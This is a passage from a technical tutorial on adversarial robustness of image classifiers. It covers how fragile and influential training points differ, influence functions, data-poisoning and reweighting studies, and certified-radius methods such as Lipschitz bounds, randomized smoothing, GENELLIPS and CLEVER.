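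Two training rules for the six points show the difference. The closest-pair rule puts the threshold midway between the two nearest points of different classes. The class-average rule puts it midway between the class averages, 1.67 and 7.33. Both give a threshold of 4.5, so each point's minimum perturbation is the same under either rule. The table shows where each rule puts the threshold after one point is removed from class A.

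| Point removed | Minimum perturbation | New threshold, closest-pair rule | New threshold, class-average rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.92 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.92 |

The point at 0 is one of the two hardest to flip, but under the class-average rule, removing it changes the prediction for a new input at 4.7 from B to A. A point can also be fragile without being influential. Suppose class A has a second point at 4 and training uses the closest-pair rule. Both points at 4 are only 0.5 from the threshold, but removing either one doesn't move the threshold.

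### Influence functions

Measuring influence directly takes one retraining for every training point. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate it from a single trained model with a formula from robust statistics. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on training point $i$ when the model has weights $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ training points. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that average loss at $\hat\theta$. Removing point $i$ changes the loss on a test point $t$ by about

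$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_t(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

The last factor is the pull of point $i$ on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the weights, which is largest in directions where moving the weights raises the loss on the other training points only slightly. The first gradient converts the change in the weights into a change in the test loss.

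If the developer keeps the point but shifts its input $x_i$ by a small $\delta$, the test loss changes by about

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_t(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i(\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta,$$

where the matrix in brackets describes how the pull changes as the input moves.

The class-average rule minimises squared distances to the class centres, so the same method can estimate how far its threshold moves. For removing the point at 0, it estimates a shift of 0.28, while the true shift is 0.42. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes a tiny change in a point's weight, and this point makes up a third of its class. With a thousand points per class, the error would be about 0.1%.

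The derivation assumes training has reached the minimum of a twice-differentiable, strictly convex loss. Deep networks have non-convex losses, and training usually stops before a minimum. Koh and Liang add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ so it has a usable inverse. They checked the result on a network with 2,616 weights that had not converged. For the 100 training images with the most influence on one test image, the predicted changes and the actual changes after retraining had a correlation of 0.86. This was a mild test, because the network was tiny and each retraining started from the existing weights.

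*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that influence estimates are fairly accurate in shallow networks, often wrong in ResNet-50 and highly imprecise on ImageNet. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) concludes that the estimates accurately describe a different effect, roughly how removing a training point would change the network if its weights and predictions were kept close to their current values.

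Retraining is a noisy way to measure a point's effect on the model. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), an experiment with small networks found a correlation near zero between the predicted and actual effects of removing single points, because random variation between training runs hid the effect of one missing point. A correlation appeared only after averaging over many random seeds. Such checks take a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 seeds and 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of 50 training examples on a small language model.

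Removing a group of points can move the weights too far for the first-order influence formula to hold. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added second-order terms, which brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

A high score also doesn't show why a point matters. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

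### Small changes to influential training images

Points the model is unsure about tend to be both influential and fragile. In logistic regression, a point's pull on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives its label. A point whose label gets 77% probability therefore has 2.3 times the pull of one whose label gets 90%, if their embeddings are otherwise alike.

Koh and Liang exploited this in an attack on the training set. They kept a pretrained encoder fixed and trained only the head, using 1,800 images of dogs and fish. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 57% of those 591, they could flip the prediction by altering one training image so slightly that its 8-bit pixel values stayed the same, then retraining the head. When they altered ten training images per target, they flipped all but one of the 591 predictions.

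In pixel space, each altered image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In the embedding, it moved by about the full corresponding distance. The encoder amplified the change, as it can for a test input.

Altering one training image flipped the model's predictions on 16 of 30 test photographs of the same dog. The image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image. These results may not carry over to networks in which every layer is retrained, and Koh and Liang expect the attack to get harder as the training set grows.

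### Giving fragile points more weight

Ordinary adversarial training counts the loss on every attacked input equally. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue that a network lacks the capacity to fit all of these inputs and should concentrate on points near the boundary. Their method, GAIRAT, minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \omega_i\,\ell(\tilde x_i, y_i),$$

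where $\tilde x_i$ is the attacked version of $x_i$ and the weights $\omega_i$ average 1.

The weight comes from $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps, out of a maximum of $K$, at which the input still has its correct label. Before rescaling, one version is

$$\omega = \tfrac12\Big[1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)\Big].$$

With $\lambda = 0$ and $K = 10$, a point that fails at once gets a weight of nearly 1, a point that survives five steps gets 0.5, and a point that survives all ten gets about 0.00005. Training starts with equal weights, for the first 30 of 100 epochs in one experiment, because the decision boundary is uninformative early on.

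The step count is a coarse proxy for the minimum perturbation. It can take only eleven values when $K = 10$, and it depends on the path that a particular attack follows.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported that GAIRAT raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 51.96% to 57.81%, using the best checkpoint from each training run. Accuracy on clean images fell from 86.92% to 85.75%. They acknowledged that the method would not work equally well against every other attack.

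Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, then modified the attack by multiplying the network's scores by ten before computing the loss. This leaves every prediction unchanged but alters the gradients the attack follows. The table gives accuracy under attack for networks at the end of training. PGD+ uses 40 steps from each of five random starts.

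| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.73% | 53.76% |
| PGD+ | 46.08% | 50.32% |
| PGD, scores multiplied by ten | 52.61% | 43.89% |
| PGD+, scores multiplied by ten | 49.96% | 43.27% |

Based on the lowest figure in each column, GAIRAT goes from about four points ahead of ordinary training to about three points behind. The size of that deficit is uncertain because the figures for ordinary training seem to come from two different networks, but GAIRAT's own drop is clear. Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to gradient masking, which ordinary checks could miss because running PGD for more steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

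They did not run AutoAttack on this network. A GAIRAT model trained with extra data had kept 59% accuracy under AutoAttack, but that figure alone doesn't show how much the reweighting contributed.

Later methods replace the step count with a continuous margin, such as the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class, to distinguish points that withstand the same number of steps. But a probability margin, like a score margin, depends on the scale of the scores, so these methods need testing against the same scaled attack. Among related methods, MART sets weights by the model's confidence on the unaltered input, and MMA gives each point its own perturbation budget.

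### Memorised label errors

A wrong label can make correctly labelled points fragile. Suppose someone mislabels the point at 1 as class B. A model that fits this label must predict B at 1, so the minimum perturbation of the point at 0 falls from 4.5 to at most 1.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) turn this into a theorem in *How benign is benign overfitting?* Suppose the data lie in small regions, each containing a single class. With enough training points, nearly every region will contain a wrong label, and any classifier that fits all the labels will have an adversarial example near every input. For a thousand equally likely regions, a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, their formula requires about a million training points.

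Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, drop the assumption about regions. They prove that at least a quarter of inputs become vulnerable once the training set is large enough, but the required size grows exponentially with the dimension. For images of MNIST's size and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.2, it exceeds $10^{500}$ if the images can fill the whole space. They also prove that no bound that holds for every distribution and classifier can be much better.

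Real networks become vulnerable with far less data. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that a network may spread a wrong label over a wide area just off the data manifold, close to many correctly labelled points, rather than confine it to a tiny spot.

Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 noisy copies of two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1, and flipped some of the labels. In a PCA plot, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training points from the opposite class. Early in training, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, there were far fewer adversarial examples. Stopping early may therefore improve robustness partly by preventing the network from memorising wrong labels.

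Human labelling errors reduce robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, about 9% and 40% of which were wrong. Random errors at the same rates made both networks more vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels. The images people mislabelled tended to be unusual, so few other images were probably close enough for the wrong labels to affect.

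Adversarial training can keep a network from fitting some wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. A standard network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had random labels. That is only about a ninth of the roughly 9,000 randomly labelled images, so the network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

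On natural data, adversarial training also fails to fit rare but correctly labelled images, which can lower accuracy on similar test images. Adversarial training with an $L_2$ perturbation budget of 1 reduced one network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images from 95.25% to 81.62%, though the unfitted rare images may explain only part of this drop.

### Removing hard points before training

Leaving out the points that are hard to learn in adversarial training can work better than giving them the most weight, as GAIRAT does. In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) score each training image by the share of epochs in which the network classifies it correctly under attack. The ranking was similar across random seeds, training methods and architectures, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the images.

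They removed the lowest-scoring images, retrained from scratch, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. As a control, they removed the same number of images at random.

| Dataset | Share removable with less than 1% loss of robustness |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50% |

Random removal reduced robustness quickly. Removing only the very lowest-scoring CIFAR-10 images made the network slightly more robust than one trained on the full set. Standard training showed the opposite pattern, and the harder half of CIFAR-10 gave higher clean accuracy than the easier half.

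The low-scoring images were mostly ambiguous rather than plainly mislabelled. Dong and colleagues report consistent findings when ranking the images by minimum perturbation, so the result also applies to fragile points.

The experiments also help explain GAIRAT's results. As Dong and colleagues removed hard images, the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack shrank. Training on hard images therefore seems to make PGD accuracy overstate a network's robustness, and giving those images extra weight, as GAIRAT does, could widen the gap. Dong and colleagues suspect that the perturbation regions of hard images from different classes overlap. Such overlap is unlikely in the input space at 8/255, given the distances Bhagoji and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 images, but an encoder could still make the regions overlap in its representation.

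*The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) presents EasyCore, which keeps easy examples and drops hard ones, and reports that this improves robustness under both standard and adversarial training. The method in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) saves computation by attacking only points selected by their position relative to the boundary and by their gradients. Pruning doesn't always save time, because most methods need a full training run or a compute-intensive optimisation to score the examples, as *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (2025) notes.

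### What to do with a fragile training point

Checking the label takes little effort, and an experiment directly supports it. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails and ranked the emails by self-influence, an estimate of how much the loss on a point would rise if the model were trained without it. Checking emails in this order found the wrong labels sooner than checking them at random or starting with the highest loss. That experiment used logistic regression, where influence estimates work well. For a deep network, a developer could instead start with the images that adversarial training fails to fit, though this would miss many errors.

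Correcting labels alone is unlikely to make a network robust. Dong and colleagues point out that benchmark datasets contain few wrong labels, and Sanyal and colleagues show that a classifier can be vulnerable even when every label is correct. More detailed labels may also help. Sanyal and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100's hundred specific classes and then merged those classes into broader ones. This network was more robust than one trained directly on the broad classes.

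If the label is right but the point is unusual, collecting similar examples is a reasonable next step. Xiong and colleagues report that robust models need more training samples than models that only have to be accurate, especially when inputs have many dimensions. Their finding is about whole datasets, so it doesn't show how much a few examples near one point would help. The new data should resemble the point, because Dong and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that unrelated data can reduce robustness.

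An ambiguous point is a candidate for removal from adversarial training, but the evidence comes from removing thousands of images at once. Average robustness can also hide harm to rare groups, so the developer should check accuracy on inputs similar to those removed. Dong and colleagues' results favour keeping hard points in standard training.

Giving a fragile point more weight has the weakest support. A developer who tries it should compare the resulting model with one trained with equal weighting, under both AutoAttack and an attack with rescaled scores. Leaving the point alone is a sensible default if it is correctly labelled, unambiguous and similar to many others, because changing one point often affects the model less than changing the random seed.

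## From a fragility score to a certified radius

A successful attack gives an upper bound on a point's minimum perturbation, while a *certificate* proves a lower bound, called the certified radius. A density plot gives neither, as we saw with the encoder $z = 0.56u + 1.92t$.

### Dividing by the encoder's constant

The simplest certificate is the bound $d/L$, where $d$ is the embedding's distance from the head's boundary and $L$ is the encoder's Lipschitz constant. In the six-point example, $L = 2$. The table compares the resulting radii with the results of an attack that changes only $u$ and so misses the most damaging direction.

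| Embedding | Certified radius | Smallest change the attack finds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 1 and 8 | 1.75 | 6.25 |
| 0 and 9 | 2.25 | 8.04 |

Each point's minimum perturbation lies between its two numbers. The point at 4 is provably more fragile than the point at 1, because even this weak attack flips it with a change of 0.89, and no change below 1.75 flips the point at 1. The ranges for the points at 1 and 0 overlap, so these numbers don't show which of the two is more fragile.

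Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state the certificate for a whole network at once. Let $m_j(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class over class $j$, and let $L_j$ be the Lipschitz constant of that lead. A change $\delta$ can cut the lead by at most $L_j\|\delta\|$, so the prediction survives if

$$\|\delta\| < \min_{j \neq \hat y} \frac{m_j(x)}{L_j}.$$

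For the point at 4, the lead is 1. It changes by 2 per unit of embedding, and so by at most 4 per unit of input, which makes the certified radius 1/4 again. For an $L_2$ budget, $L_j$ is the maximum length of the lead's gradient. Weng and colleagues also give a local version that uses only gradients within a distance $R$ of the input. The local constant is never larger than the global one, but the radius it certifies can't exceed $R$.

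*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses a single constant $K$ for the whole vector of scores. In $L_2$, a perturbation $\delta$ can change the gap between two scores by at most $\sqrt{2}K\|\delta\|$, so the certified radius is $m/(\sqrt{2}K)$, where $m$ is the margin. Because $K$ is the same for every point, the radius ranks the points exactly as the margin does.

A tight Lipschitz constant is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound on the network's constant, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 100. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) found such products usually too loose to be useful.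 *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes LipMIP, a method that computes the exact constant for ReLU networks on a bounded set of inputs but needs much more computation than multiplying the layers' constants.

Another option is to design every layer so that the product stays small and reasonably tight. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how such networks certify an input with a single forward pass. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks with a constant of 1 and up to two billion parameters. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, they report certified accuracy up to 8 points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks. (*Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.)

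Most pretrained encoders don't have this design. Many use attention layers, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) excluded attention-based networks from its experiments because standard attention is not Lipschitz-continuous. An encoder with standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant to divide by, although it can still have a local one around each input.

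### A certificate from noise

Randomized smoothing works with any network, but it certifies a different classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and predicts the class that the network chooses most often. Let $p > 1/2$ be the probability that the network chooses this class on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that no change shorter than

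$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in $L_2$ can alter the smoothed prediction, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$.

This is because, among all classifiers with the same $p$, the vote falls fastest when the boundary is flat and the input moves straight towards it. For a flat boundary at distance $d$, $p = \Phi(d/\sigma)$, so the vote reaches one half after a move of $d = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. For any other boundary with the same $p$, the input must move at least as far. The earlier image that lay 0.5 from a flat boundary kept its class on 97.7% of copies under noise of 0.25. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.977) \approx 2$, the formula gives $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, which matches that distance.

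The exact value of $p$ is unknown, so the method draws $n$ noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit that exceeds $p$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Even if all $n$ copies agree, that limit is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, because if $p$ were smaller, all $n$ copies would agree with probability less than $\alpha$. With 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the limit is 0.99993 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993) \approx 3.81$, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ no certified radius can exceed about 1.9.

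This ceiling gives the least fragile points the same certified radius. In the six-point example, suppose the head is smoothed by adding noise of 0.5 to the embedding. About 84% of the noisy copies of the point at 4 stay in class A, which certifies a radius of about 0.49 after allowing for sampling error. The points at 1 and 0 are 3.5 and 4.5 from the threshold, but practically no copies of either cross it, so both get a certified radius of 1.9. Raising the ceiling to 2.5 would take about 24 million copies per point.

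More noise also raises the largest radius that can be certified, to about 3.8 at $\sigma = 1$, but on real images it hides detail needed for classification. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) therefore chooses among several noise levels instead of fixing one for all inputs. It reports that this gives strong results at both small and large radii, which a single level could not achieve.

The guarantee is also statistical. If an analyst certifies 10,000 points at $\alpha = 0.001$ each, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most ten.

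More important for anyone ranking points, the radius applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the network inside it. For example, the network that wrongly assigns embeddings between 0.1 and 0.2 to class B changes its prediction for the point at 0 after a move of 0.1. Under noise with standard deviation 0.5, only 7.6% of the point's noisy copies fall in that interval, so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of about 0.7 there. That radius guarantees nothing if a developer deploys the network without smoothing.

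*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise using a local linear approximation of the network, and reports that this makes certification nearly ten times faster. The resulting radius is guaranteed for the actual network only if the calculation also bounds the approximation error.

### Fitting a Gaussian to each class

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) seek a certificate that needs neither noise nor a specially designed network. They use ellipsoids in the embedding as the small regions that the localisation theorem requires. Their classifier, GENELLIPS, starts from FARE-4, a version of the CLIP image encoder already fine-tuned to resist attack. They freeze this encoder and train a few layers on top, with a loss that pushes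 each class towards a round Gaussian cloud in 128 dimensions.

They then fit a Gaussian to each class. For class $i$, let $\mu_i$ be the average embedding, $\Sigma_i$ the covariance matrix and $\pi_i$ the class's share of the data. The head predicts the class with the highest score

$$s_i(z) = -(z-\mu_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1}(z-\mu_i) - \log\det\Sigma_i + 2\log\pi_i.$$

The first term is the squared distance to the class's centre, measured in units of the class's spread in each direction. The other terms favour compact and common classes. This head is quadratic discriminant analysis.

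Because the scores are quadratic, a short calculation gives the radius. Let $*$ be the predicted class and suppose the embedding moves by $\eta$. The lead over class $i$ changes by

$$\eta^\top W_i\,\eta - 2\,\eta\cdot v_i,$$

where $W_i = \Sigma_i^{-1} - \Sigma_*^{-1}$ and $v_i = \Sigma_*^{-1}(z-\mu_*) - \Sigma_i^{-1}(z-\mu_i)$. Let $m$ be the margin, $c$ the length of the longest $v_i$ and $\lambda$ the smallest eigenvalue of any $W_i$. Every lead then stays at or above $m - 2c\|\eta\| + \lambda\|\eta\|^2$, which is positive as long as $\|\eta\|$ is below

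$$R_z = \frac{m}{c + \sqrt{c^2 + \max(-\lambda, 0)\,m}}.$$

When $\lambda$ is positive, the formula ignores the help that the quadratic term would give and returns $m/(2c)$.

A one-dimensional example checks the formula. Two equally common classes have variance 1 and centres at 0 and 4, and the point is at 1. The scores are −1 and −9, so $m = 8$. The two parts of $v$ are 1 and −3, so $c = 4$, and $\lambda = 0$ because the variances are equal. The radius is $8/(4+4) = 1$, which is exactly the distance from the point to the boundary at 2. The formula is also exact for the six points, because their two fitted variances are equal, which puts the threshold at 4.5.

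This derivation uses only the formula for the scores, so the radius in the embedding holds for any data, even if the embeddings don't follow Gaussians. The paper's theorem states it only for a perfect fit. A poor fit makes the classifier less accurate or its margins smaller.

For imperfect fits, Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove a separate bound on certified accuracy. Let $P$ be the true distribution of embeddings and $Q$ the fitted mixture, and let their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly $Q$ approximates $P$, be at most $\varepsilon$. Then

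$$\mathrm{CertAcc}(P) \ge \mathrm{CertAcc}(Q) - \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

A divergence of 0.02 lowers the guarantee by at most 10 percentage points, while a divergence of 2 leaves no guarantee. Small errors add up in 128 dimensions. If the coordinates are independent and each contributes 0.01, the total divergence is 1.28 and the reduction can be as large as 80 points.

The evidence for a close fit is that every class in both image datasets passed a normality test. Passing means only that the test found no significant departure from a Gaussian, and it doesn't give a value for $\varepsilon$. The proof also counts all the embeddings that the rule certifies, whether or not their predictions are right. A bound on accuracy would require $P$ and $Q$ to be close as joint distributions over embeddings and labels. An analyst with labelled test images can avoid these problems by measuring certified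 accuracy on them.

Another theorem gives the number of samples per class the fit needs to bring the radius within $\epsilon$ of the one the true Gaussians would give. The proof gives an error proportional to $(d/n)^{1/4}$ for $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, so $n$ should be proportional to $d/\epsilon^4$, but the theorem states that it is proportional to $(d/\epsilon)^{1/4}$. For 128 dimensions and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the proof's formula gives about 1.3 million samples and the theorem's gives 6. The mistake doesn't affect the certificate, which is valid for whatever parameters the head uses.

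### From the embedding back to the input

An attacker changes the input, so one must divide the radius in the embedding by $L_x$, the encoder's local Lipschitz constant around $x$:

$$R_x = \frac{R_z}{L_x} = \frac{m}{L_x\Big(c + \sqrt{c^2 + \max(-\lambda,0)\,m}\Big)}.$$

In the theorem as printed, $L_x$ multiplies only the square root, but it should multiply $c$ as well. If the encoder doubles every input, then $L_x = 2$ and the point at 1 comes from an input of 0.5. The boundary at 2 corresponds to an input of 1, which is 0.5 away. The correct formula gives this distance, $8/(2 \times 8) = 0.5$. The printed formula gives $8/(2 \times 4 + 4) \approx 0.67$, so it certifies inputs on the wrong side of the boundary. Whenever $L_x$ exceeds 1, the printed radius is too large, by a factor of up to two.

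The last line of the paper's proof puts $L_x$ in the right place but adds a factor of $\lambda$ to the denominator, which would mean dividing by zero in this example. Both look like misprints. The paper doesn't say which formula the experiments used.

### GENELLIPS on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Emmanouilidis and colleagues compare GENELLIPS with four earlier certified models on CIFAR-10. The second row shows the best result among the four for each column.

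| | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENELLIPS | 90.1% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |
| Best of the four | 86.2% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% |

On ImageNet, the strongest rivals use diffusion models, which are image generators that can remove the noise before the classifier sees the image.

| | Certified at 1.0 | At 2.0 | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure (diffusion) | 67.0% | 42.2% | 36.5 |
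| Denoising with a pretrained diffusion model | 54.3% | 29.5% | 25.6 |
| GENELLIPS | 45.7% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| Best figure without diffusion | 45.0% | 30.4% | not reported |

GENELLIPS took 2.7 minutes, making it 9 to 13 times faster than the diffusion methods but only about 10% faster than ordinary randomized smoothing, which took 3.0 minutes. Most of GENELLIPS's time probably goes into estimating $L_x$, since evaluating the closed formula takes almost no time. If the speed-up that *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports carries over to this setting, smoothing would be faster than GENELLIPS.

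GENELLIPS's one-point lead over models from 2022 on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 1.0, doesn't establish that it is ahead today. The CIFAR-10 baselines date from 2019 to 2022 and leave out diffusion denoising, which appears in the ImageNet table. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) claims the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.75 and 1.00, with gains of 2.7 and 3.8 points, and Hu and colleagues also claim state-of-the-art results there.

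The 18-point lead at 0.5 is harder to dismiss, but some of it may come from the encoder rather than the Gaussian head, because FARE-4 inherits CLIP's training on a very large collection of images. The figures also count as certified accuracy only if $L_x$ is a true upper bound.

### CLEVER estimates the constant

Emmanouilidis and colleagues obtain $L_x$ with CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced alongside the certificate above. They designed it for networks too large to analyze exactly. CLEVER samples batches of random points within a distance $R$ of the input, computes the length of the gradient of the lead at each point, and keeps the largest value from each batch. Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 points with $R = 5$.

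The largest gradient in a sample is usually smaller than the largest in the whole ball, so CLEVER extrapolates. By extreme value theory, the maxima of large samples can follow only three families of distributions. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper endpoint. CLEVER fits it to the 500 maxima and takes the fitted endpoint as the Lipschitz constant. The score is the smaller of $R$ and the lead divided by this constant.

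The score estimates a lower bound on the size of the perturbation needed to change a prediction, so it is too high if an attack succeeds with a perturbation smaller than the score. Weng and colleagues checked for this using the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong search for short $L_2$ perturbations. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the score exceeded the smallest perturbation the attack found for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. On two other networks, this happened for at most 4% of images. A stronger attack could reveal more images whose scores are too high.

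Weng and colleagues say that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. But on a network with one hidden layer trained on CIFAR-10, when the attack targeted the runner-up class, the average score was 0.599, more than twice the average successful change of 0.262.

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) makes the general objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels before passing it to a fragile network. This barely changes the network's behavior, but the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so every gradient CLEVER samples is zero and the network appears almost insensitive to its input.

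CLEVER is meant only for functions that have a Lipschitz constant, and a true staircase has none, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up one part in $10^{12}$ of each step, half a million random samples of an image with 3,072 coordinates have less than a 0.2% chance of landing on even one ramp. He adds that rounding in a computer can unintentionally flatten gradients in the same way, and that CLEVER does not detect this.

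The reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), computes gradients through a smooth approximation of the problematic step and obtains sensible scores even for the staircase. This works if the analyst knows that the step is there. Goodfellow had already granted that an informed user could remove it. His concern was the user who gets a good score and can't tell whether to believe it.

CLEVER can be accurate on well-behaved networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* found its scores close to the true minimum perturbations from Reluplex, an exact verifier. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) found its estimated Lipschitz constants about 1% lower on average than validated ones. This error is small but unsafe, because a constant that is too low makes the radius too large. In one run, CLEVER estimated the constant at about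 127 at one point in training and below 4 at every other point. The validated method confirmed that 127 was wrong.

GENELLIPS applies CLEVER to a harder problem than the one Weng and colleagues tested. They worked with a classifier's lead, the score of one class minus the score of another, which is a single number with a single gradient. An encoder outputs a vector, so its Lipschitz constant is the most it can stretch a small input change in any direction. GENELLIPS doesn't explain how it adapts CLEVER to vector outputs.

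If the true constant were twice the estimate for every image, each radius would halve, and only the images now counted as certified at 1.0 would be certified at 0.5. Certified accuracy at 0.5 would fall from 78.2% to 40.5%, below all four baselines. If the experiments used the misprinted formula, accuracy could fall just as far even with correct constants.

### What would turn the estimate into a proof

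GENELLIPS needs a proven upper bound on $L_x$ that holds for every input within the claimed radius. More sampling can't supply one because, as *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020) notes, the largest gradient among sampled points is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, prove local bounds that scale to AlexNet and VGG-16, two older image classifiers. Their method tracks which units output zero near the input, which makes the bounds tighter than global ones. It covers ReLU, linear and max-pooling layers, so an encoder with attention layers would need an extension.

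Changing the encoder may be easier. A network like LipNeXt has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by construction, and one could train the Gaussian head on its embeddings. A certified radius in the embedding would then also hold in the input, without having to estimate the constant. However, the head would lose the benefit of CLIP's pretraining, and it is unclear how much accuracy would remain.

Until then, a GENELLIPS radius is best treated as a fragility score. It may well be a good one, since it combines the distance to the boundary with an estimate of how far the encoder stretches nearby inputs, which a margin alone leaves out.

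### Certificates for a shifted dataset

Some certificates bound the average loss over a whole dataset after an adversary shifts it. They are useful when future data may differ from current data, but they don't give a radius for any single point.

Zhu, Nemmour and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Kernel Smoothing*, replace the loss $\ell$ at each training point $x$ with a larger one:

$$\ell^k(x) = \sup_u\, \ell(u)\, e^{-\|u-x\|^2/\sigma}.$$

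The opponent may choose any input, but the kernel discounts the loss there by its distance from the original point. The resulting score approaches the ordinary loss as the bandwidth $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, and the worst loss at any input as $\sigma$ grows without limit. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a correctly classified point with minimum perturbation $r$ scores $e^{-r^2/\sigma}$, so the scores rank points by fragility. In the six-point example's embedding, with $\sigma = 1$, the points at 4 and 5 score 0.78, the others score almost zero, and the average is 0.26.

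Rearranging the definition gives the guarantee $\ell(u) \le \ell^k(x)\,e^{\|u-x\|^2/\sigma}$. If every point moves by at most 0.5, the error rate can't exceed $0.26 \times e^{0.25} \approx 0.33$. It reaches this bound when the points at 4 and 5 move to the threshold and fail.

Zhu, Nemmour and colleagues found that training a ResNet-20 image classifier with this loss was at least competitive with an earlier method based on the Wasserstein distance.

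*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds how much an opponent with an average transport budget can raise the average loss. For each point, let $\Delta(t)$ be the most that the loss can rise when the point moves by at most $t$. Chu takes the largest $\Delta(t)$ over all points at each $t$ and draws the lowest concave curve that lies on or above these values. The height of this curve at the budget is the upper bound.

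For the six points, the largest rise jumps from 0 to 1 at $t = 0.5$, so the concave curve climbs in a straight line from 0 at $t = 0$ to 1 at $t = 0.5$. At a budget of 0.1, the curve's value is 0.2, which an opponent can achieve by moving a total mass of 0.2 from the points at 4 and 5 to the threshold. The usual alternatives fail here because the loss jumps, so it has no Lipschitz bound, and is flat on either side of the jump, so an estimate from gradients predicts no damage.

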